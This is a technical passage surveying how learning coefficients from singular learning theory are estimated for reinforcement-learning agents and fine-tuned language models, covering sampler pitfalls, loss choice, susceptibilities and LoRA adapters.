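As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of stored rollouts by this figure gives the equivalent number of fresh rollouts. A batch of 4,800 stored rollouts is equivalent to about 2,500 fresh ones at 64 steps and less than one at 1,000 steps.

Reweighting is usually harder than this for trained agents, because their policies are nearly deterministic. If the policy at $w^*$ makes a particular mistake once in 1,000 steps and the candidate makes it once in 100, the second moment of the importance weight is 1.08 per step and about 147 over 64 steps. If the policy at $w^*$ never makes the mistake, no stored rollout contains it, and the two methods' estimates have different means.

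*Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026), a paper on learning from fixed datasets, also names high variance as the drawback of weighting whole trajectories. It mentions estimating how often each policy visits each state instead, but this often requires stored data that cover the states each candidate policy visits. A sampling chain that can run the environment avoids both problems.

### Settings and cost

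For each trained agent, Elliott and colleagues ran five chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step, a localisation of 200 and a step size of $10^{-6}$. Each estimate therefore used 144 million episodes, nearly twice the number used to train the agent, which took 8,138 batches of 9,600 episodes, or about 78 million.

Elliott and colleagues ran five chains per checkpoint rather than the usual four, because the mean regret of a chain varies more than a supervised loss does. Each chain takes roughly an hour on one graphics card, so a checkpoint takes five GPU-hours, while a full training run takes about three hours on a slightly older card. Estimates at 18 checkpoints in each of 25 runs would take about 2,250 GPU-hours, even for a small gridworld. Supervised experiments on small networks need less compute. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other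 phase transitions* (2025) used between 400 and 2,000 steps and a localisation of 1 or 5.

### Three ways a chain goes wrong

Elliott and colleagues list three pitfalls that guided their choice of settings. One is that the sampling chain can train the model. The chain's gradient step is a policy gradient step, so with weak localisation, a high $n\beta$ and a small step size, the chain can spend much of its time at policies better than $w^*$.

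The chain can also drift off to generic policies when localisation is weak, $n\beta$ is low and the step size is large. In supervised learning, cross-entropy has no upper bound, so the loss keeps rising as a network gets worse and its gradient still leads back towards better networks. Regret is bounded, and a mouse that never finds the cheese has the same regret however it wanders, so only the Gaussian pull can bring the chain back. If generic policies have a regret of 0.8 and $w^*$ has none, a chain stuck among them gives an estimate of 800 when $n\beta = 1000$, whatever the true $\lambda$.

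A milder form of this problem may affect chains that behave well. Elliott and colleagues' estimates for agents that had become nearly optimal average about 329, so the sampled policies had about 0.33 more regret than the agent, in a gridworld where returns never exceed 1. The estimate thus describes how performance degrades across a fairly wide neighbourhood, not in the limit that defines $\lambda$.

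The remaining pitfall is noise, which dominates when the localisation is strong and $n\beta$ is low, because the chain then stays so close to $w^*$ that regret barely changes. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 0.3 and we measure the baseline $G_n(w^*)$ on a single batch of 4,800 episodes. The baseline is then off by about 0.004. Multiplying by $n\beta$ makes this an error of about 4 in the estimate, and a longer chain doesn't reduce it. In a small gridworld we can avoid this error by computing the exact regret of $w^*$, but in most environments we can't.

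Strong localisation also biases the estimate, even without noise. In a direction where regret rises as $a\,x^2$, the true contribution to $\lambda$ is $1/2$. An ideal sampler gives

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{a}{a+a_0}, \qquad a_0 = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 n\beta}.$$

With a localisation of 200 and $n\beta = 1000$, $a_0 = 0.1$, and directions with curvature much smaller than this add little to the estimate. This can have a large effect in the detour problem, where regret is $u^2|v|^2$. The table gives the estimates a perfect sampler would return at three optimal policies with $n\beta = 1000$.

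| Policy | True $\lambda$ | Localisation 200 | Localisation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never detours, would never err (the origin) | 1/2 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Never detours, would err half the time | 1/2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Detours half the time, never errs | 2 | 1.6 | 0.50 |

With the gridworld's localisation, two policies with the same $\lambda$ get estimates that differ by a factor of five. With a localisation of 1, the first two estimates are right, but the third is wrong because the sampler moves from the starting policy into the much larger set of policies that never detour. No single localisation suits all three policies. The gridworld agent has many more parameters and presumably steeper directions, so the bias in its estimate could be smaller, but nobody knows its true $\lambda$.

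### Negative estimates

A learning coefficient is always positive, but its estimate is an average difference in regret, so the estimate is negative whenever the sampled policies do better than $w^*$ on average. This is expected if $w^*$ is not a local minimum.

Suppose regret has slope $s$ in some direction at $w^*$ and no curvature. The gradient pushes the chain downhill until the Gaussian balances it at a distance of $n\beta\sigma^2 s$. This contributes $-(n\beta)^2\sigma^2s^2$ to the estimate, or $-5000\,s^2$ with the gridworld settings, so a slope of 0.1 gives $-50$. Curved directions add positive contributions, so a negative estimate shows that something is wrong, but the total may still be positive when $w^*$ is not a minimum. The danger is greatest on plateaus partway through training, where regret stays nearly level for a while before it falls again, because these need not be local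 minima. On the earliest such plateau in the gridworld, Elliott and colleagues' estimates averaged about 28, and an unnoticed slope of 0.05 would lower such an estimate by 12.5.

Supervised chains can also escape from a genuine critical point. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), a study of a small autoencoder, found that a badly chosen step size could make the chain drop from a high-loss critical point to a lower-loss phase. Smaller steps helped but required longer chains. Elliott and colleagues instead associate small steps with chains that train the model. Both could be right, since large steps can throw a chain out of a shallow minimum, and small steps let a chain closely follow a downward slope if it didn't start at a minimum.

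Discarding the chains that go negative and averaging the rest would bias the result upwards. It is safer to check the regret along each chain and treat a steady fall below the starting value as evidence that $w^*$ has no local learning coefficient.

### What is proved about the sampler

Elliott and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to $\lambda$ as $n\beta$ grows if the samples are drawn independently from the annealed posterior restricted to a small neighbourhood of $w^*$. There are two gaps between this theorem and the estimates computed in practice.

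One gap is that the Gaussian has no boundary, so at a fixed width a large enough $n\beta$ moves the posterior to the region with the lowest regret, however far away it is. At a suboptimal plateau, the estimate then goes to minus infinity. At an optimum, it goes to the coefficient of the simplest optimal policy, which may not be $w^*$. In the detour problem with a localisation of 200, the estimate for the policy that detours half the time would fall from near 2 to $1/2$, but only once $n\beta$ reached roughly $10^{16}$. In practice, the method therefore depends on staying well short of the limit in which the theorem holds.

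The other gap is SGLD itself. With a constant step size, it converges to a slightly wrong distribution even on well-behaved convex problems, and Elliott and colleagues list the size of this bias as an open question. Shrinking the steps over time removes the bias, but only under assumptions that neural networks typically violate. As Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local*, the convergence proofs require that the gradient not grow too quickly far from the minimum. In a deep linear network with $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so with two or more layers the gradient grows too quickly. Bounded regret doesn't solve this. For example, if an agent's return is $\sigma(w_1w_2w_3)$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function, the return stays between 0 and 1, but its derivative with respect to $w_1$ at $w_1 = 0$ is $w_2w_3/4$, which grows quadratically as $w_2$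 and $w_3$ grow together.

Without a proof, the best available check is to run the sampler on models whose coefficients are known exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland did this for five samplers, using deep linear networks. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD's average error was close to zero, a significant fraction of its chains diverged, and it consistently underestimated $\lambda$ at the most degenerate points. Preconditioned SGLD, the kind Elliott and colleagues used, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by complexity, but it overestimated $\lambda$ at less degenerate points. When its step size was too large, the failure was easy to spot because the estimates were orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of half the number of parameters.

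These results support the choice of sampler, but they involve fixed datasets and squared error. The losses are also only moderately degenerate. In a deep linear network, $\lambda$ is always half the number of independent constraints that define the set of minima near the point. For other losses $\lambda$ can be lower, as with $w^4$, which has one constraint but $\lambda = 1/4$.

There does not seem to be a comparable benchmark for reinforcement learning, but part of one would be easy to build from a one-step task. The agent sees an input $x$, and its action is the output vector of a deep linear network plus random noise from a fixed distribution. Its reward is minus the squared distance between the action and $Bx$, for some fixed matrix $B$. The regret equals the loss in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, so the known coefficients carry over, but the sampler has to work with fresh, noisy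 rewards.

Such a task would not test long episodes, bounded returns, or early actions that determine which later parameters matter. Small decision problems could test some of these. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact local coefficient of any polynomial in two variables in a finite number of steps. Regret in a finite decision problem is a polynomial in the action probabilities, so if those probabilities are polynomials in two parameters, we can compute the coefficient exactly and compare it with the estimate from a chain.

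## Estimates on fine-tuned language models

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own loss. Pretraining fits the model to ordinary text, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fits it to example responses, and preference optimisation or reinforcement learning then changes it again. All these losses are functions of the same weights, so a learning coefficient for the finished model depends on which loss the researcher picks.

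Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used a small but typical recipe to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model, to do arithmetic with made-up symbols in place of numbers. They ran SFT for 20 passes over 2,048 worked solutions, then reinforcement learning on 1,024 prompts without solutions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The objective in such training is usually the average reward over the prompts, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.05. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, uses the model immediately after SFT as the reference.

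### Choosing the loss

In the table, $w^*$ stands for the weights whose complexity we want to measure.

| Loss | Question it answers | Is $w^*$ a minimum? | Are the data fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | How tightly does predicting ordinary text constrain the weights? | Roughly, for the base model; generally not after post-training | Yes |
| SFT loss | How tightly do the example responses constrain them? | Roughly, if SFT came last and converged | Yes |
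| Preference loss | How tightly do the recorded comparisons constrain them? | Roughly, if preference optimisation came last and converged | Yes |
| Cloning loss on the model's own responses | How many constraints must a copy satisfy to behave the same way? | Always | Yes, once recorded, but each model has its own |
| Regret over prompts | How freely can the weights vary without losing reward? | Only if training reached a local optimum of the reward | Only the prompts; each candidate writes its own responses |
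| Regret plus a KL penalty | How freely can they vary without losing reward or leaving the reference? | Only if training converged with the same penalty | Only the prompts |

The word "roughly" refers to two problems. Training usually stops before the gradient vanishes, and a model that has seen 2,048 examples 20 times may be near a minimum for those examples but not for the distribution they came from.

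It is often unclear whether a model whose reward has stopped rising has reached a local minimum of regret. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave some models worked solutions in only one of two reasoning styles. During reinforcement learning on harder problems, these models stalled at about 50 or 60 per cent accuracy, while models that had seen both styles passed 95 per cent. A stalled model may be at a local minimum of regret, or on a very gentle slope where training almost never samples the better style.

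Regret can also fail to reflect how training changed a model. Clay and colleagues trained models with random rewards. On a narrow set of prompts that a model already tended to answer correctly, this could reinforce the right answers. On a broad set, it made the model's outputs more random and degraded its abilities. But if the reward is independent of the response, regret is zero everywhere and $\lambda = 0$, regardless of the prompts used or how much the model changed.

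Even with an informative reward, the quantity the training code optimises may weight responses differently than regret does. For example, *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that averages its clipped surrogate over tokens instead of responses, so longer responses count for more.

Fine-tuning on insecure code shows how much the choice of loss matters. Models trained to write such code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the landscape along the direction of this fine-tuning with that along the direction of fine-tuning on secure code. The two were similarly wide when measured on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Only the safety measure showed that the insecure direction was harmful. These plots follow single directions and do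 not estimate a volume exponent, but a coefficient based on general knowledge could miss a change in safety for the same reason.

### The pretraining loss after post-training

Post-training moves the weights away from the minimum of the pretraining loss, which is a problem for estimating the local learning coefficient with that loss. The advantages of using it are that the data are fixed and a base model is available for comparison.

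Suppose post-training leaves a one-parameter model with loss $L(w) = w^2$ at $w = 0.3$. There is no learning coefficient at this point, because smaller values of $w$ have a lower loss. The set where $L(w) < L(0.3) + \varepsilon$ contains an interval below 0.3 whose length does not shrink to zero with $\varepsilon$. Measuring the set where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of 0.09 does not help. Near 0.3 that set has length about $\varepsilon/0.3$, so its exponent is 1, and the exponent would be 1 at any point with a nonzero slope, in a model of any size.

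A sampler still returns an estimate. With $n\beta = 1000$ and a localisation of 200, the samples cluster near $w = 0.03$, where the loss is far below its value of 0.09 at $w = 0.3$, and the estimate is $-89$. At the true minimum, the same sampler gives 0.45. Raising the localisation to a million keeps the samples close to 0.3 and changes the estimate to $-0.36$, so the estimate mostly reflects the sampler settings. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) derives the general formula for a quadratic loss.

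Smaller displacements are harder to detect. If post-training leaves the parameter at 0.02, the estimate is 0.06, which looks like a legitimate value for a very simple model.

Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing fixed inputs and using the cloning loss, which has an exact minimum at the checkpoint. On pretraining text, this loss measures how tightly the model's current predictions constrain its weights, which is probably what most people want from the pretraining loss.

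### Measurements during pretraining

Most work on language models has followed the coefficient through pretraining. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that changes in the estimate mark stages of learning in small transformers. Elliott and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the coefficient rises during transitions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the estimator of Lau and colleagues to larger networks, using preconditioned sampling. According to Ji and colleagues, these networks include Pythia open language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

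A researcher can also estimate the coefficient by varying only some of the weights and holding the rest at their trained values. George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) introduced this restricted coefficient in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* and used it to separate the roles of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text.

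Ji and colleagues applied the restricted version to Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks, for a total of 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints from pretraining. The task was to predict the closing bracket in a nested sequence. Researchers can independently identify the components responsible for this by removing or altering them. The final model predicts 59.5 per cent of closing brackets correctly when there are four types of bracket.

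Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampler, at standard localisation, moved each weight by several times its magnitude and changed the model's predictions. When the localisation was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no influence on the samples. An estimate at this scale can therefore describe either a region far from the trained model or the sampler's Gaussian. They instead confined the samples to a region where the predictions stay the same, and computed the part of the estimate that comes from the curvature of the loss.

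Between adjacent checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in the effect of removing that component, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. This held on independent inputs, but much of the correlation reflects a trend shared by the whole model. The number of constrained directions, which is closer to what $\lambda$ measures, gave results more specific to each component. It tracked changes in effect across components generally, but not the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. The evidence comes from one base model and one task, and the clearest correlation is for total curvature, which researchers can measure without singular learning theory.

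Restricted coefficients also do not add up to the coefficient of the whole model. In the detour problem, the regret is $u^2|v|^2$. At the origin, varying $u$ alone leaves regret at zero because $v = 0$, and varying $v$ alone leaves it at zero because $u = 0$. Both restricted coefficients are therefore 0, while the joint coefficient is $1/2$. Ji and colleagues give a similar example of two redundant components, where removing either has no effect but removing both does. The sum can also be too large. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, each parameter has a restricted coefficient of $1/2$, and the joint coefficient is also $1/2$.

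### Susceptibilities of a reward model

A learning coefficient summarises the neighbourhood of a model in one number. Susceptibilities use the same samples to ask how particular training data affect particular behaviours. Let $\phi(w)$ be a quantity of interest, such as the loss on a benchmark, and let $\langle\phi\rangle$ be its average over the localised posterior. The susceptibility of $\phi$ to a training example $z$ is the rate at which $\langle\phi\rangle$ changes as the data distribution shifts towards $z$, divided by $n\beta$. It equals a covariance under the unshifted posterior,

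$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell_z - L\right],$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on $z$ and $L$ is the average loss. Suppose the sampled models that do unusually badly on $z$ also do badly on the benchmark. The covariance is then positive, the susceptibility is negative, and giving $z$ more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, computed susceptibilities for a reward model, a language model fine-tuned to score responses. They trained Gemma 2 9B Instruct on a fixed set of human preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, so the training was ordinary classification. They then sampled around the trained model with $n\beta = 300$ and estimated a susceptibility for each of 74,508 preference pairs.

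Wang and colleagues aimed to reduce the model's preference for long and elaborately formatted answers. In the benchmark RM-Bench, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style on the Hard part, and the correct answer does on the Easy part. They calculated weights for the training pairs that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, then retrained the model on the reweighted data. Average accuracy over five training runs rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on Hard, fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on Easy, and stayed about the same overall.

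The intervention also had the side effect of lowering Easy accuracy by 44 percentage points on safety prompts that the model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced this to 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and restoring the normal weight of those pairs reversed about two-thirds of the drop. The weights also worked on the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, but much less well on Llama 3.1 8B.

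These results suggest that samples around a fine-tuned language model contain usable information about its training data, but they do not show that the samples give an accurate estimate of $\lambda$. The calculation assumes a small change in the data, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their change was large. They chose the strength of the intervention using the same two benchmarks on which they report results. The sampling took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

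Part of the method should carry over to reinforcement learning. Regret over a set of prompts is the average of the regret on each prompt, so the same covariance would predict the effect of giving one prompt more weight. It would not predict the effect of giving a single response more weight, because the policy determines how often each response occurs.

### No estimate after reinforcement learning

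There do not seem to be any published estimates of $\lambda$ for a language model after SFT, preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. The reward model above is the closest case, but Wang and colleagues did not report its learning coefficient. For reinforcement learning, the nearest evidence is the gridworld estimates of Elliott and colleagues.

One likely reason is the amount of computation required. The gridworld chains used 144 million episodes for each trained agent. At 500 tokens per response, a language model would have to generate 72 billion tokens for the same number of rollouts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues generated at most about 256,000 responses in the whole reinforcement learning stage of their experiments. Reusing stored responses would take less computation, but importance weights become too noisy over hundreds of tokens.

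Their arithmetic task would still be a good place for a first attempt. Responses are short, a program can check them, and the reward rises quickly when the model learns which reasoning style suits which problem. In the free energy formula that Elliott and colleagues prove for regret, as in Watanabe's, a simple region with worse performance gives way to a more complex and better one as data accumulate, so the theory predicts that $\lambda$ increases during such a rise.

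### Measuring in adapter weights

Developers often fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds to each chosen weight matrix $W$ a product $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a $d \times d$ matrix, *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) gives the number of trainable parameters as $2dr$ instead of $d^2$. With $d = 1000$ and $r = 64$, the rank that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, LoRA trains 128,000 parameters instead of a million.

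Sampling only the adapter takes less compute and better matches how the model was trained. Training that changes only the adapter can at best reach a minimum among the weights that the adapter can produce. The loss may still slope downwards in other directions, and those slopes would affect the estimate if all the weights were sampled.

The adapter's coefficient measures something different from the coefficient of the full weights. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the adapter's update $BA$ and an ideal change $T$ to the weight matrix. In the full weights, every entry affects the loss and $\lambda = d^2/2$, or 500,000 for $d = 1000$. In the adapter, $\lambda$ depends on the rank of $T$.

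- If $T$ has rank $r$, the products $BA$ near $T$ vary in $2dr - r^2$ independent directions. The missing $r^2$ are changes that multiply $B$ by an invertible matrix and $A$ by its inverse, which leave the product the same. So $\lambda = (2dr - r^2)/2$, or 61,952.
- If $T = 0$, the ideal adapter makes no change. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) describes the usual starting point, with $B = 0$ and random entries in $A$. There the loss is close to a positive quadratic function of $B$ alone, so $\lambda = dr/2$, or 32,000.

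The coefficient thus nearly doubles between an untrained adapter and a fully trained one, although the loss has the same shape in the full weights. A researcher who measured the coefficient before and after training could mistake this for a large increase in the complexity of what the model had learned. The theorem that $\lambda$ doesn't depend on coordinates doesn't apply here, because it requires an invertible change of coordinates and many pairs $(B, A)$ give the same product.

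One way around this is to merge the trained adapter into the weights, then attach a new adapter with $B = 0$ and the same random $A$ to both the original and the merged model. With the cloning loss, each model is an exact minimum, and the sampler explores the same directions around both.

When most of the network is held fixed, a component's estimate depends on the weights around it, and reinforcement learning changes some parts of the network sooner than others. Tomihari found that the output classifier, the matrix that turns the network's final features into token scores, finishes changing sooner than the other parameters. In the two-weight network that predicts $w_1w_2x$, suppose $w_2$ goes from 0.1 to 0.2 while $w_1$ stays the same. With unit-variance inputs, squared error and the gridworld's sampler settings, the estimate restricted to $w_1$ rises from 0.05 to 0.14, although the exact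 restricted coefficient remains $1/2$.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Most questions about fine-tuning compare checkpoints, such as whether reinforcement learning made the model more complex. Both checkpoints must be measured with the same loss, but they are rarely minima of the same training loss. The SFT model isn't at a minimum of regret, and the reinforcement learning model isn't at a minimum of the SFT loss. In the table of losses, only the cloning loss suits both, since each model minimizes the divergence from itself.

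The two measurements also need the same contexts. If each model supplies its own responses, a difference in the estimates may come from the text or from the weights. In theory, the exact coefficient is the same whichever model supplies the responses. With a finite set of prompts and a maximum length, two softmax models can produce the same responses, so the frequencies of their contexts differ by bounded factors. Ji and colleagues add that finite estimates can still differ. For long responses the factors are so large that this equality is useless in practice, and it fails if the developer's sampling method excludes unlikely tokens. It is better to pool the two models' responses and evaluate each model on all of them.

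Even then, a change in confidence can look like a change in complexity. Suppose one parameter $w$ sets a token's probability $p = \sigma(w)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When $w$ changes by $x$ from its trained value, the cloning loss is about $\tfrac12 p(1-p)x^2$ for small $x$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. With $n\beta = 1000$ and a localisation of 200, the estimate is 0.28 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.02 at $p = 0.99$. Tomihari's analysis explains why reinforcement learning tends to increase a model's confidence. Some estimates should therefore fall after training, even when the exact coefficient stays the same.

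Keeping the sampler settings fixed doesn't remove this effect, but changing them would add another. The remedy is to repeat both measurements over a range of values of $n\beta$ and localisation. If the order of the two models reverses within that range, the comparison reflects the scale of the measurement more than a difference between the models.

### What to report

To interpret an estimate on a fine-tuned model, a reader needs the following information.

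1. The loss, written out in full. For regret, this includes the reward, the reference model, the penalty's weight and whether the average runs over tokens or responses.
2. The prompts and contexts, with the model and sampling method that produced any responses. Estimates from the training prompts and from held-out prompts answer different questions.
3. Evidence that $w^*$ is a minimum. The cloning loss guarantees it. For other losses, the report should give the size of the gradient at $w^*$ and show how the loss changed along each chain.
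4. The weights that varied. For an adapter, the report should give its rank, whether it was the trained adapter or a new one, and what happened to the rest of the network.
5. The values of $n\beta$, localisation and step size, the number and length of the chains, and any preconditioning.
6. How far the samples moved. The average rise in loss, or the drop in reward, tells the reader whether the sampled models still behave like the trained one.
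7. The spread between chains and between training runs, along with the estimate that curvature alone would give. Without the last of these, nobody can tell whether the learning coefficient adds anything to a simpler measure.
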